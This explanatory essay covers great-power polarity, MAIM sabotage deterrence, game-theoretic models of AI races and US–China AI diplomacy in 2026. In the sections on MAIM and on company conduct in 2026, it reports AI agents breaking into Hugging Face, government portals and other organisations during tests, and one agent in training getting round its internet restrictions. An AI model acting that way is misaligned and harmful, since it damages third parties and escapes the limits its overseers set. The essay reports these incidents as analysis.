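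He also doubts that decentralised groups can punish well. While advising a scheme that let users of the Ethereum blockchain direct grants to projects, he proposed letting them also pay to reduce a project's grant, and many people hated the idea. Defensive technology reduces how often a community has to agree on whom to punish. In 2025 he added that in stories of AI takeover, the attacker tends to have futuristic weapons while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today.

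Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) admires Buterin's essay but raises several problems. Most technologies have both harmful and protective uses, and a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine. Markets also tend to undersupply safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin doesn't specify how he would change these incentives. Openness may not spread power very far either, since hardly anyone has the skill to modify an open-source browser, though AI might help with that.

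Strengthening defence only partway could even make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is very strong. They do worse when attack is very strong, because wars are likely, though these wars tend to be short and do less damage. They do worst in between, when preventing war takes heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large. If attack were initially easy, a partial improvement in defence might therefore lead states to spend more on arms and suffer more destructive wars, even if the weaker ones survived longer.

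Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if we knew how. If there are none, he finds d/acc very sensible. If some exist, he thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid learning them, which no filter or patch can do for us. Rival powers would then all have to agree not to do certain research, and a single country that continued in secret could end everyone's protection.

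## Two powers or many, and the US–China rivalry in AI

Two powers could suppress a dangerous technology more easily than five could, because fewer would have to agree and keep their word. Scholars have argued since the Cold War about whether two powers are also less likely to fight, a question that matters now because the United States and China lead the world in AI.

### Waltz against Deutsch and Singer

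Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. Each power knows whom to fear, so it watches one rival closely and responds to every gain. Allies matter less because neither power depends on them for survival. China's turn to communism in 1949 and its later break with the Soviet Union did little to change the balance between the Soviet Union and the United States. With several powers, a leader has to guess who will side with whom, and a wrong guess can start a war. Waltz conceded that two powers tend to overreact, since each treats a setback anywhere as its own. He considered America's war in Vietnam an example.

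Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer reached the opposite conclusion in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). A system of *n* powers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers make one pair and five make ten. With more pairs, a government is more likely to need today's opponent as a trading partner or an ally against someone else, so it has reason to hold back.

With more powers, each government also has less attention for any one quarrel. If a government divides its attention evenly among its rivals, each rival gets all of it in a world of two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. Deutsch and Singer assumed that a quarrel leads to war only if it takes up some minimum share of a government's attention. If that share were 30 percent, no quarrel among five such powers would reach it.

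But five powers form ten pairs, and a war could start between any of them. If each pair had a 1 percent chance of going to war in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one war would be 1 percent with two powers and 9.6 percent with five. For five powers to be as safe as two, each pair would have to be only about a tenth as likely to fight. Powers also rarely divide their attention evenly among their rivals. Before 1914, Britain and Germany were preoccupied with each other's fleets, although Europe had several other great powers.

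Alliances create further problems when there are many powers. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder compared the two world wars. In 1914 Germany believed it could not survive Austria-Hungary's defeat, and France believed the same about Russia, so a quarrel over Serbia drew in all of them. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would take on the burden of stopping Hitler. Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders in 1914 did not dare wait because they expected attackers to win quickly, while most leaders in the 1930s thought waiting was safe because they expected defences to hold.

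### What the statistical tests found

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tested these theories on wars between 1816 and 1965. In a 1978 article, he used alliance patterns to measure the number of blocs and how tightly each held together. The number of blocs did not predict war, but in the twentieth century wars tended to follow periods when blocs were tightening. In *Risk, Power Distributions, and the Likelihood of War* (1981), he found that no distribution of power was reliably linked to peace or war.

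He also explained why. Both sides of the debate agree that more powers create more uncertainty, but Waltz assumes that uncertain leaders blunder into war, while Deutsch and Singer assume that they become cautious. But leaders differ in how much risk they will accept. An even chance of gaining or losing a province attracts a ruler who likes risk and deters a cautious one, so uncertainty has no consistent effect on the chance of war.

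Edward Mansfield measured inequality among the great powers in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992). His index is 0 when all are equally strong and 1 when one holds all the power. For two powers, it is the difference between their shares, so a split of 60 to 40 gives 0.2. He compared the index with the number of wars that began in the following years, from the early nineteenth century to the 1960s. Wars involving great powers were most common at moderate levels of concentration, and rarer when power was spread evenly or held mostly by one state.

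These tests provide little evidence about bipolarity, because the data include only about twenty years of it. If two rivals had a 2 percent chance of fighting each year, regardless of how many other powers there were, they would have about a 67 percent chance of staying at peace for twenty years and about a 41 percent chance of staying at peace for the 44 years from 1945 to 1989. The superpowers also had nuclear weapons for most of that time, so nobody can separate the effect of having two powers from that of the bombs.

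Older cases suggest that nuclear weapons did more than bipolarity to keep the Cold War from becoming a major war. Dale Copeland noted in 1996 that Athens and Sparta, Rome and Carthage, and France and the Habsburgs all fought major wars when they were the two leading powers of their systems. He argued that a declining power is more tempted to attack when it has only one rival to beat and no third power waiting to profit from its exhaustion.

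### Peace and the survival of the system

Writers in this debate have used "stability" to mean both the absence of major war and the survival of a system in which no state takes over the rest. Waltz admitted in 1993 that he had once confused the two. Europe's multipolar system lasted about three centuries and had many wars. The bipolar system had no war between the superpowers, but it ended in less than half a century, when the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States with no equal.

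Competition between great powers can guard against lock-in only while at least two of them survive. Deutsch and Singer thought that bipolar systems fail sooner than systems of several powers, though these also fail eventually because great powers disappear and nothing guarantees a replacement. Suppose each great power has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in a given century. With two powers, the chance that at most one is left at the end is 19 percent. With five, it is about 1 in 2,200. These figures assume that one power's fall does not make the others more likely to fall. In ancient China it did, because Qin grew stronger with every state it conquered.

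Peace still matters to the comparison, because a nuclear war could destroy both powers or leave one in charge of what remained.

### Whether AI has two powers

Whether the United States and China are equals depends on what one measures. At market exchange rates, China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's, which gives 0.2 on Mansfield's index for the two countries alone. But 80,000 Hours estimates that America has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which gives 0.88, close to one-power dominance. China's models nonetheless trail America's by only months.

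Other countries matter mainly as suppliers. ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan could slow either power by refusing to sell, though neither country could easily build a leading AI industry alone. This weakens Waltz's claim that two great powers can do without their allies. If China seized Taiwan, the United States could lose the factories that make most of its advanced chips, so it has a stronger reason to fight there than it had in Vietnam. In 1914, great powers could not risk losing an ally, and the danger Christensen and Snyder saw in that situation could therefore also arise with only two great powers.

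Countries other than the US and China may still gain some independence through open models. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. A country could keep running an open model without China's permission, but the operator of the shared cloud could cut off that country's access to the platform.

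Private companies also complicate the rivalry, because they build the leading models in both countries. In Waltz's bipolar world, the two governments controlled the most dangerous weapons. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* describes how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several American government websites. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power station's systems, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had ordered it.

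The United States leads in AI, China is the only strong challenger, and a few suppliers could slow down either country. The political contest is closer to bipolar than the distribution of computing power is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A power that cannot match its rival's AI might still be able to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang is Meta's chief AI officer.

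Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state racing for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, endangers its rivals. It could dominate them if it succeeds, or put everyone at risk if it loses control of its AI. Rivals therefore have reason to threaten sabotage. They could start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a model, then attack data centres or power supplies with cyberweapons, and finally bomb data centres. A state that expected this would not make an outright bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because sabotage is relatively easy.

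If they are right, a weaker power could remain independent without keeping up with the leader, as long as it could reach the leader's computers. But a leader could use the same methods to keep its challengers behind for good, since their data centres are vulnerable too.

It is hard to detect a bid for dominance in time to sabotage it. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but sabotage has to come before a project succeeds, when the project may look like ordinary commercial work. Suppose that one in 100 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that spies recognise such a bid 90 percent of the time but wrongly flag 5 percent of ordinary projects. They would flag about six of every 100 projects, and each flagged project would have only about a 15 percent chance of being a real bid. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not what is running inside it or whether a better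 algorithm has made it ten times as useful.

Governments would also have to agree on what justifies sabotage. AI improves in small steps, and a state could take many of them without any one seeming worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call defining escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects "wicked problems", meaning open-ended problems with no purely technical solution. They recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, give one another some view into their data centres and build those centres far from cities.

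Locating data centres far from cities would reduce deaths from an attack, but bombing one would still mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power. A cyberattack could be misread too, if the target feared the intruder was also seeking access to its nuclear command systems. Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it deters only if the target eventually works out who did it and why.

Past sabotage has mostly delayed programmes without ending them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer could recover faster if it had copies of its model elsewhere, although new chips might take years to obtain.

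The threat also becomes harder to manage with more powers, because each additional rival might attack by mistake. On this point, Waltz's case for two powers is stronger than Deutsch and Singer's case for many.

### What security experts dispute

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about where the danger lies. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania centre, commissioned their papers.

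Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are. Like Waltz, she treats misjudgement as the main cause of war. She suggests that faster and more open progress might be safer because everyone would soon know where they stood. But her proposal requires competitors to be open with one another, and competition gives them a reason to keep secrets. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety.

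James Fearon doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy a rival's whole arsenal on the first attempt, without having tested the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect them from networks. He concludes that even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

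Fearon's argument undercuts MAIM, because if a rival's superintelligence cannot disarm you, you have much less reason to bomb its data centres. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders could still attack if they wrongly believed a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm them. To prevent an attack, he suggests protecting AI facilities so that it looks likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering benefits such as shared technology. Threatening retaliation is the least reliable of these against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

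Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider ordinary arms control unsuitable because civilian and military AI are often the same software, and inspectors would have to examine a state's most valuable secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry recognisable marks or run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. Two powers could form such a cartel more easily than ten, but a cartel that enforces safety standards could also keep newcomers out.

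### US–China talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments began to discuss some of these dangers in 2026, without settling much. At their summit in Beijing in May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine.

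By late September the United States and China had held their first talks on AI, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington that month, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026), while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

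On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but expected the competition to continue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Officials still had to work out the details of the incident channel then, according to Veja.

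Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Bessent's claim that the presidents had also agreed never to let AI take major military actions on its own. Such an agreement would go further than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks mentioned the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommended. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

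The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it, and China still refuses three-way arms reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). American and Chinese officers also met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea, and Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

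These talks address misjudgement, the danger that both Waltz and Kreps emphasise. An incident channel would help if a company's agents attacked something in the other country. It would not reveal a secret project, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Neither government has agreed to limit how powerful its AI may become, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow any global regulation to "control or stifle" it.

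### Whether two blocs would protect as well as many

A balance between two blocs is easier to upset than one among several. If two equal blocs each produce half the world's output, either needs to grow only slightly faster than the other to outproduce everyone else combined. If five equal powers trade freely, one would have to grow fourfold relative to the other four to outproduce them combined.

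A few powers can also collude more easily than many, just as a small cartel should hold together better than a large one. They could do this by leaving one another's regimes alone. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in December 2026 that the United States was not seeking regime change in China. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, although the International Criminal Court has issued an arrest warrant for Putin. Jonathan Eyal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, commented that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Such restraint makes war less likely, but it also removes some of the outside pressure that is supposed to keep a bad regime from lasting.

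During the Cold War each superpower also intervened in countries on its own side. Soviet troops crushed reform in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the CIA helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected president in 1954. Some countries did change sides or break away, including Yugoslavia in 1948 and Egypt in the 1970s. Leaving a bloc would be harder for a country whose hospitals, factories and army ran on AI that its patron could switch off.

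A world with two blocs has some advantages over one with many. Fewer governments would control the most dangerous weapons, and each bloc would be large enough to make its own chips and defend itself. One alternative can also be enough for people who want to leave, as West Germany was for East Germans in 1989, provided that it is freer and lets them in.

Having more powers makes it more likely that at least one free place survives. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance that all of them did would be 9 percent with two powers and about 0.2 percent with five. But these chances would not be independent if AI gave every government the same cheap surveillance and obedient police at about the same time. If there were a 10 percent chance that such tools turned every government into a permanent tyranny, the chance that nowhere remained free would be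 at least 10 percent, even with a hundred powers.

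## Races for advanced AI as a cost of competition

Having several independent powers makes it more likely that somewhere stays free, but it also gives each of them a reason to rush the development of advanced AI. The first developer of a very powerful AI might win most of the profits or a decisive military lead, while an accident with that AI could harm everyone. Each developer therefore gets the full benefit of skipping a safety test but bears only part of the added risk. This can make a race dangerous even without a war, though rival states might also fight over AI.

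The usual argument for racing to build advanced AI is that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get 3 if both go slowly and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes these payoffs, arguing that racing leaves less time for caution, that winning may be worth less than racers expect, and that racing provokes opponents to race. If these objections cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, each developer does better by going slowly if the other does, but still does better by racing if the other races. The two could then avoid a race if each trusted the other to go slowly.

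Governments might struggle to build that trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival would be worse.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety do.

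A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Armstrong and his colleagues call *e* "enmity". It is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose *n* teams all choose safety *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut raises its AI's chance of failure by *ε*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the winner whose AI fails, so the risk of failure deters it less, while the gain from cutting safety stays the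 same.

Information about capabilities also raises the risk. With full enmity and *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A leader that knows it is only 0.3 ahead is under pressure to lower its safety level. The second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety 0.3 below the leader's. With full enmity, the second team would take almost any risk rather than lose, so the leader is secure only if it lowers its safety to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70 percent. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to lower its safety.

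More teams do not always make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability and *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams that know nothing and *µ* = 2, halving *e* cuts it from 60 to 20 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies this idea to companies and finds that they would develop AI more safely if they promised to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes, since they would then have less to fear from losing.

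These results depend on the assumptions that the first success is decisive and that teams choose their level of safety once, without reacting to one another. So far, being first has not been decisive, since the lead among AI models has changed about every seven weeks.

### Racing when the prize is a bad bet

Companies may keep racing to build AGI even when each would prefer that nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to cause a disaster. Each firm expects to gain from AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level and to lose if it is above, but they race in both cases.

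A simplified example, not taken from their paper, shows the same pattern. Each firm spends a share *a* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is *a*. The winner of a safe race gains 1 and the losers get nothing, but every firm loses 1 in a disaster. When each of *n* firms chooses its best response to the others, they all choose *a* = (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1).

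| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Expected value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

With three firms, each breaks even, so adding a fourth gives them all an expected loss from pursuing AGI. With five, a firm that quit would still face a 27 percent chance of disaster from the other four. It would expect to lose 0.27 by leaving and only 0.14 by staying, so it stays. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hurt firms outside the race, so they may as well compete and hope to win.

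The example depends heavily on assuming that one firm takes the whole prize. If each losing firm also gained 0.5 from safe AI, five firms would spend only 17 percent on speed and each would expect to gain 0.33. This version may better fit companies that sell similar products to the same customers. The example also assumes that safety work always slows a firm down, although customers may refuse to buy an AI that can't be trusted.

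Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the extra resources can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, but they make it more dangerous above a critical number of firms. Limits on computing power could therefore help or harm, depending on how many firms there are. A public project that put safety first might also encourage private firms to be more careful.

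A binding promise by one firm can also help. In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to spending 15 percent on speed, the other's best reply falls from 20 to 18 percent. The chance of disaster falls to about 17 percent, and both firms' expected gains rise.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms race despite an expected loss. The prospect of shared ruin deters nuclear powers but not these firms, because a state that doesn't launch its missiles avoids retaliation, while a firm that holds back from AGI is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. The paper proposes making developers liable for harm. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but liability for smaller accidents would give developers a reason to avoid the failures that could also cause the largest ones.

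### Whether two rivals are worse than five

Mattias Polborn had reached a different conclusion about numbers a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). The paper starts from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk, but later accepted a limit of about three chances in a million.

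In Polborn's model, developers choose how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but the least restricted version determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A developer that is stricter than its rivals weakens its own technology without making anyone safer, so all developers end up with the same restrictions, set by the most reckless one. If all of them are totally reckless, they can always remain so, because none gains by being the only careful one.

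Polborn's formula shows how far developers loosen their restrictions even in the safest stable outcome. Suppose developers value victory a tenth as much as they fear catastrophe. In a contest between two equals, 1 percent more strength raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 52.5 percent. Two such rivals loosen their restrictions until a further 1 percent of strength would cut everyone's chance of survival by 0.24 percent. Five rivals stop at 0.16 percent, because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide a contest among five. By the same formula, adding a third rival makes things worse if developers value victory more than they fear catastrophe.

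The two models reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about which developers can cause a disaster. In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause one, so a team that expects to lose thinks less about its own safety. In Polborn's, any developer can. In reality, both winners and losers could probably cause accidents, since a company far from first place can still lose control of a powerful system. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that fewer developers are safer, although in most of these models a single developer would rush less than two.

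### When two companies can hold back

In the models so far, developers decide only once, but companies in a real race watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. That risk continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

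In a hypothetical race between two firms, each firm's profits grow 20 percent a year from its own progress at full speed and shrink 10 percent a year from its rival's. Safety research advances at half the firms' full speed, and running ahead of it carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. If that risk is below 5 percent, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 10 percent, permanent racing is not stable, because even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while. If safety research advanced at four-fifths of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2 and 4 percent.

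In one of Fudenberg and Koh's middle cases, a leader that slows down until a rival determined to race catches up gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is small, but it makes slowing down unilaterally irrational. If the leader is far ahead of safety research, it may never stop, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. An agreement is therefore easier to reach early in a race.

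Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a company can hide its progress for six months, and companies doing safety research advance at half speed, a company that cheats can secretly gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Independent evaluators inside the companies would shorten the time that progress stays hidden. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the risk, but the teams in their model could use what they learned only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can make their own restraint depend on their rival's, but only if they can see what the rival is doing.

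### What AI companies did in 2026

Some AI companies' behaviour fitted the racing models closely. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved staff and money away from planned products. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, argued that stopping alone would help nobody if others carried on. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model reasons in the same way when its rival always races.

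Security incidents led AI companies to pause some of their work in 2026. The historian Ferguson (2026) had written in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June that only money and physical limits constrained the race between companies, a claim that was too strong by the end of the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in training got round its internet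 restrictions.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused without waiting for their rivals to agree, which the simple racing models do not predict. One reason may be that the harm did not fall on everyone equally. Each company faced investigations and embarrassment over its own accidents, much as it would under the liability rules that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes. The models also treat disaster as a single final event, so the firms in them never get a warning from a smaller accident. OpenAI and Anthropic also lost little by pausing. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so a two-week pause gave most competitors no chance to catch up. In November, a newer OpenAI model apparently still shared first place on Epoch AI's index.

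Employees and executives also called for a collective slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. As the prisoner's dilemma would predict, they asked for something no company could do alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea.

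Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This fits the prediction that one firm's commitment makes others more cautious, although Altman's promise concerned evaluators and didn't limit speed. Executives can also praise a slowdown while giving up very little. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If Polborn is right that the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone, agreement among most companies would not be enough.

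### The defence of competition

Competitors and other outsiders can expose a developer's failures. Hugging Face, a victim of the July attack, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face was not racing OpenAI, but it was independent and had good reason to publicise the attack. If a single worldwide project ran all AI development, it might own the damaged computers and employ the investigators. Staff who disagreed with its methods would have no competing developer to join, and nobody would have a different system to compare with the project's.

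Merging the competitors could replace one danger with another. Suppose a race among three firms has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a single merged project has a 10 percent chance. If the merged project avoids disaster, there is a 20 percent chance that its controllers use it to rule permanently. The merged project's total chance of disaster or permanent rule is then 28 percent, slightly worse than the race. The merger would be better only if the chance of permanent rule after avoiding disaster were below about 17 percent. This comparison counts the two outcomes as equally bad and assumes that the winner of a race would not seize power.

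Agreements might reduce the pressure to race while leaving the competitors independent. *Against racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation, perhaps backed by careful deterrence, would bring most of the promised benefits with much less risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms stay separate and hold back without a government, because each knows that the other will race if it does. As with cartels, such restraint should be harder to sustain among ten firms than between two. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that rivals' inspections of each other's research slow a race during development but make it unstable when a final dash could win.

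Governments could help enforce a slower pace, but critics warn that the rules might mainly protect established companies' profits. A licence that only a few companies could afford would make an agreement easier to police, but it would also make new challengers less likely. Rules that limited only the most dangerous work and left smaller developers alone would be safer for plurality.

### How a race could end plurality

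A race for advanced AI can lock in the future through catastrophe or victory. Human extinction would end every independent power, and it counts as lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent anyone from competing with it again. Racing could also change which values the competitors end up serving, even if nobody wins. If independent powers kept racing, the world would face these dangers with every new generation of AI.

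In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader with full enmity (*e* = 1) takes complete precautions only if it is at least 1 point ahead. A large lead therefore makes an accident less likely, but it also brings the leader closer to dominating everyone else. Lowering enmity eases this conflict because a smaller lead is then enough for full precautions. If rivals had secure rights to share in the benefits and this reduced *e* to 0.3, the leader would need a lead of only 0.3. Rivals would have to believe that the winner would honour those rights after it no longer needed their cooperation.

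## How competition can fix values that nobody chose

Competition can determine what the future is like even if no competitor wins outright. The ways of life that help their followers grow fastest will spread, and they may displace others that most people would have preferred. If only one remained, competition among many independent powers would have locked in an outcome that no ruler imposed.

### How small advantages take over

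For selection to happen, competitors have to differ, pass on most of their traits, and have some traits that make them grow faster. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), compared a firm's routines to genes, because a firm keeps them as its staff come and go, and a profitable firm spreads them by expanding. States differ in how they tax and recruit, and conquerors impose their own methods, as Qin did in China. Cultures spread through children and converts. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade sex and relied on converts, shrank from several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century to a handful today. The Amish have large families, keep most of their children in the faith, and have been doubling about every twenty years.

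AI systems can meet the same conditions. Developers build many different models, train new ones partly on the answers of older ones, and give the most computing power to the models that attract customers.

Suppose a type starts with 1 percent of a population and grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the rest. To reach 99 percent, its odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, must rise 9,801-fold, from 1/99 to 99. With continuous compounding, that takes ln(9,801)/0.01, or about 920 years. With a 10-point advantage, it takes about 92. The early stages are easy to miss, because after a century the type with the 1-point advantage still has only 2.7 percent of the population.

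Imperfect inheritance can stop the spread. If 0.5 percent of the faster type's members switched to the other type each year, the faster type would never exceed half the population. At 2 percent, it would disappear. Human organisations lose traits when people leave or forget. Exact copies of an AI system would lose almost nothing, so traits with much smaller advantages could spread among them.

### Farming

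Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and that almost no one would have chosen. The term excludes compromises between the leading powers, even ones that give none of them what they most wanted, and the results of competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections. The definition leaves open whether an evolutionary future is good.

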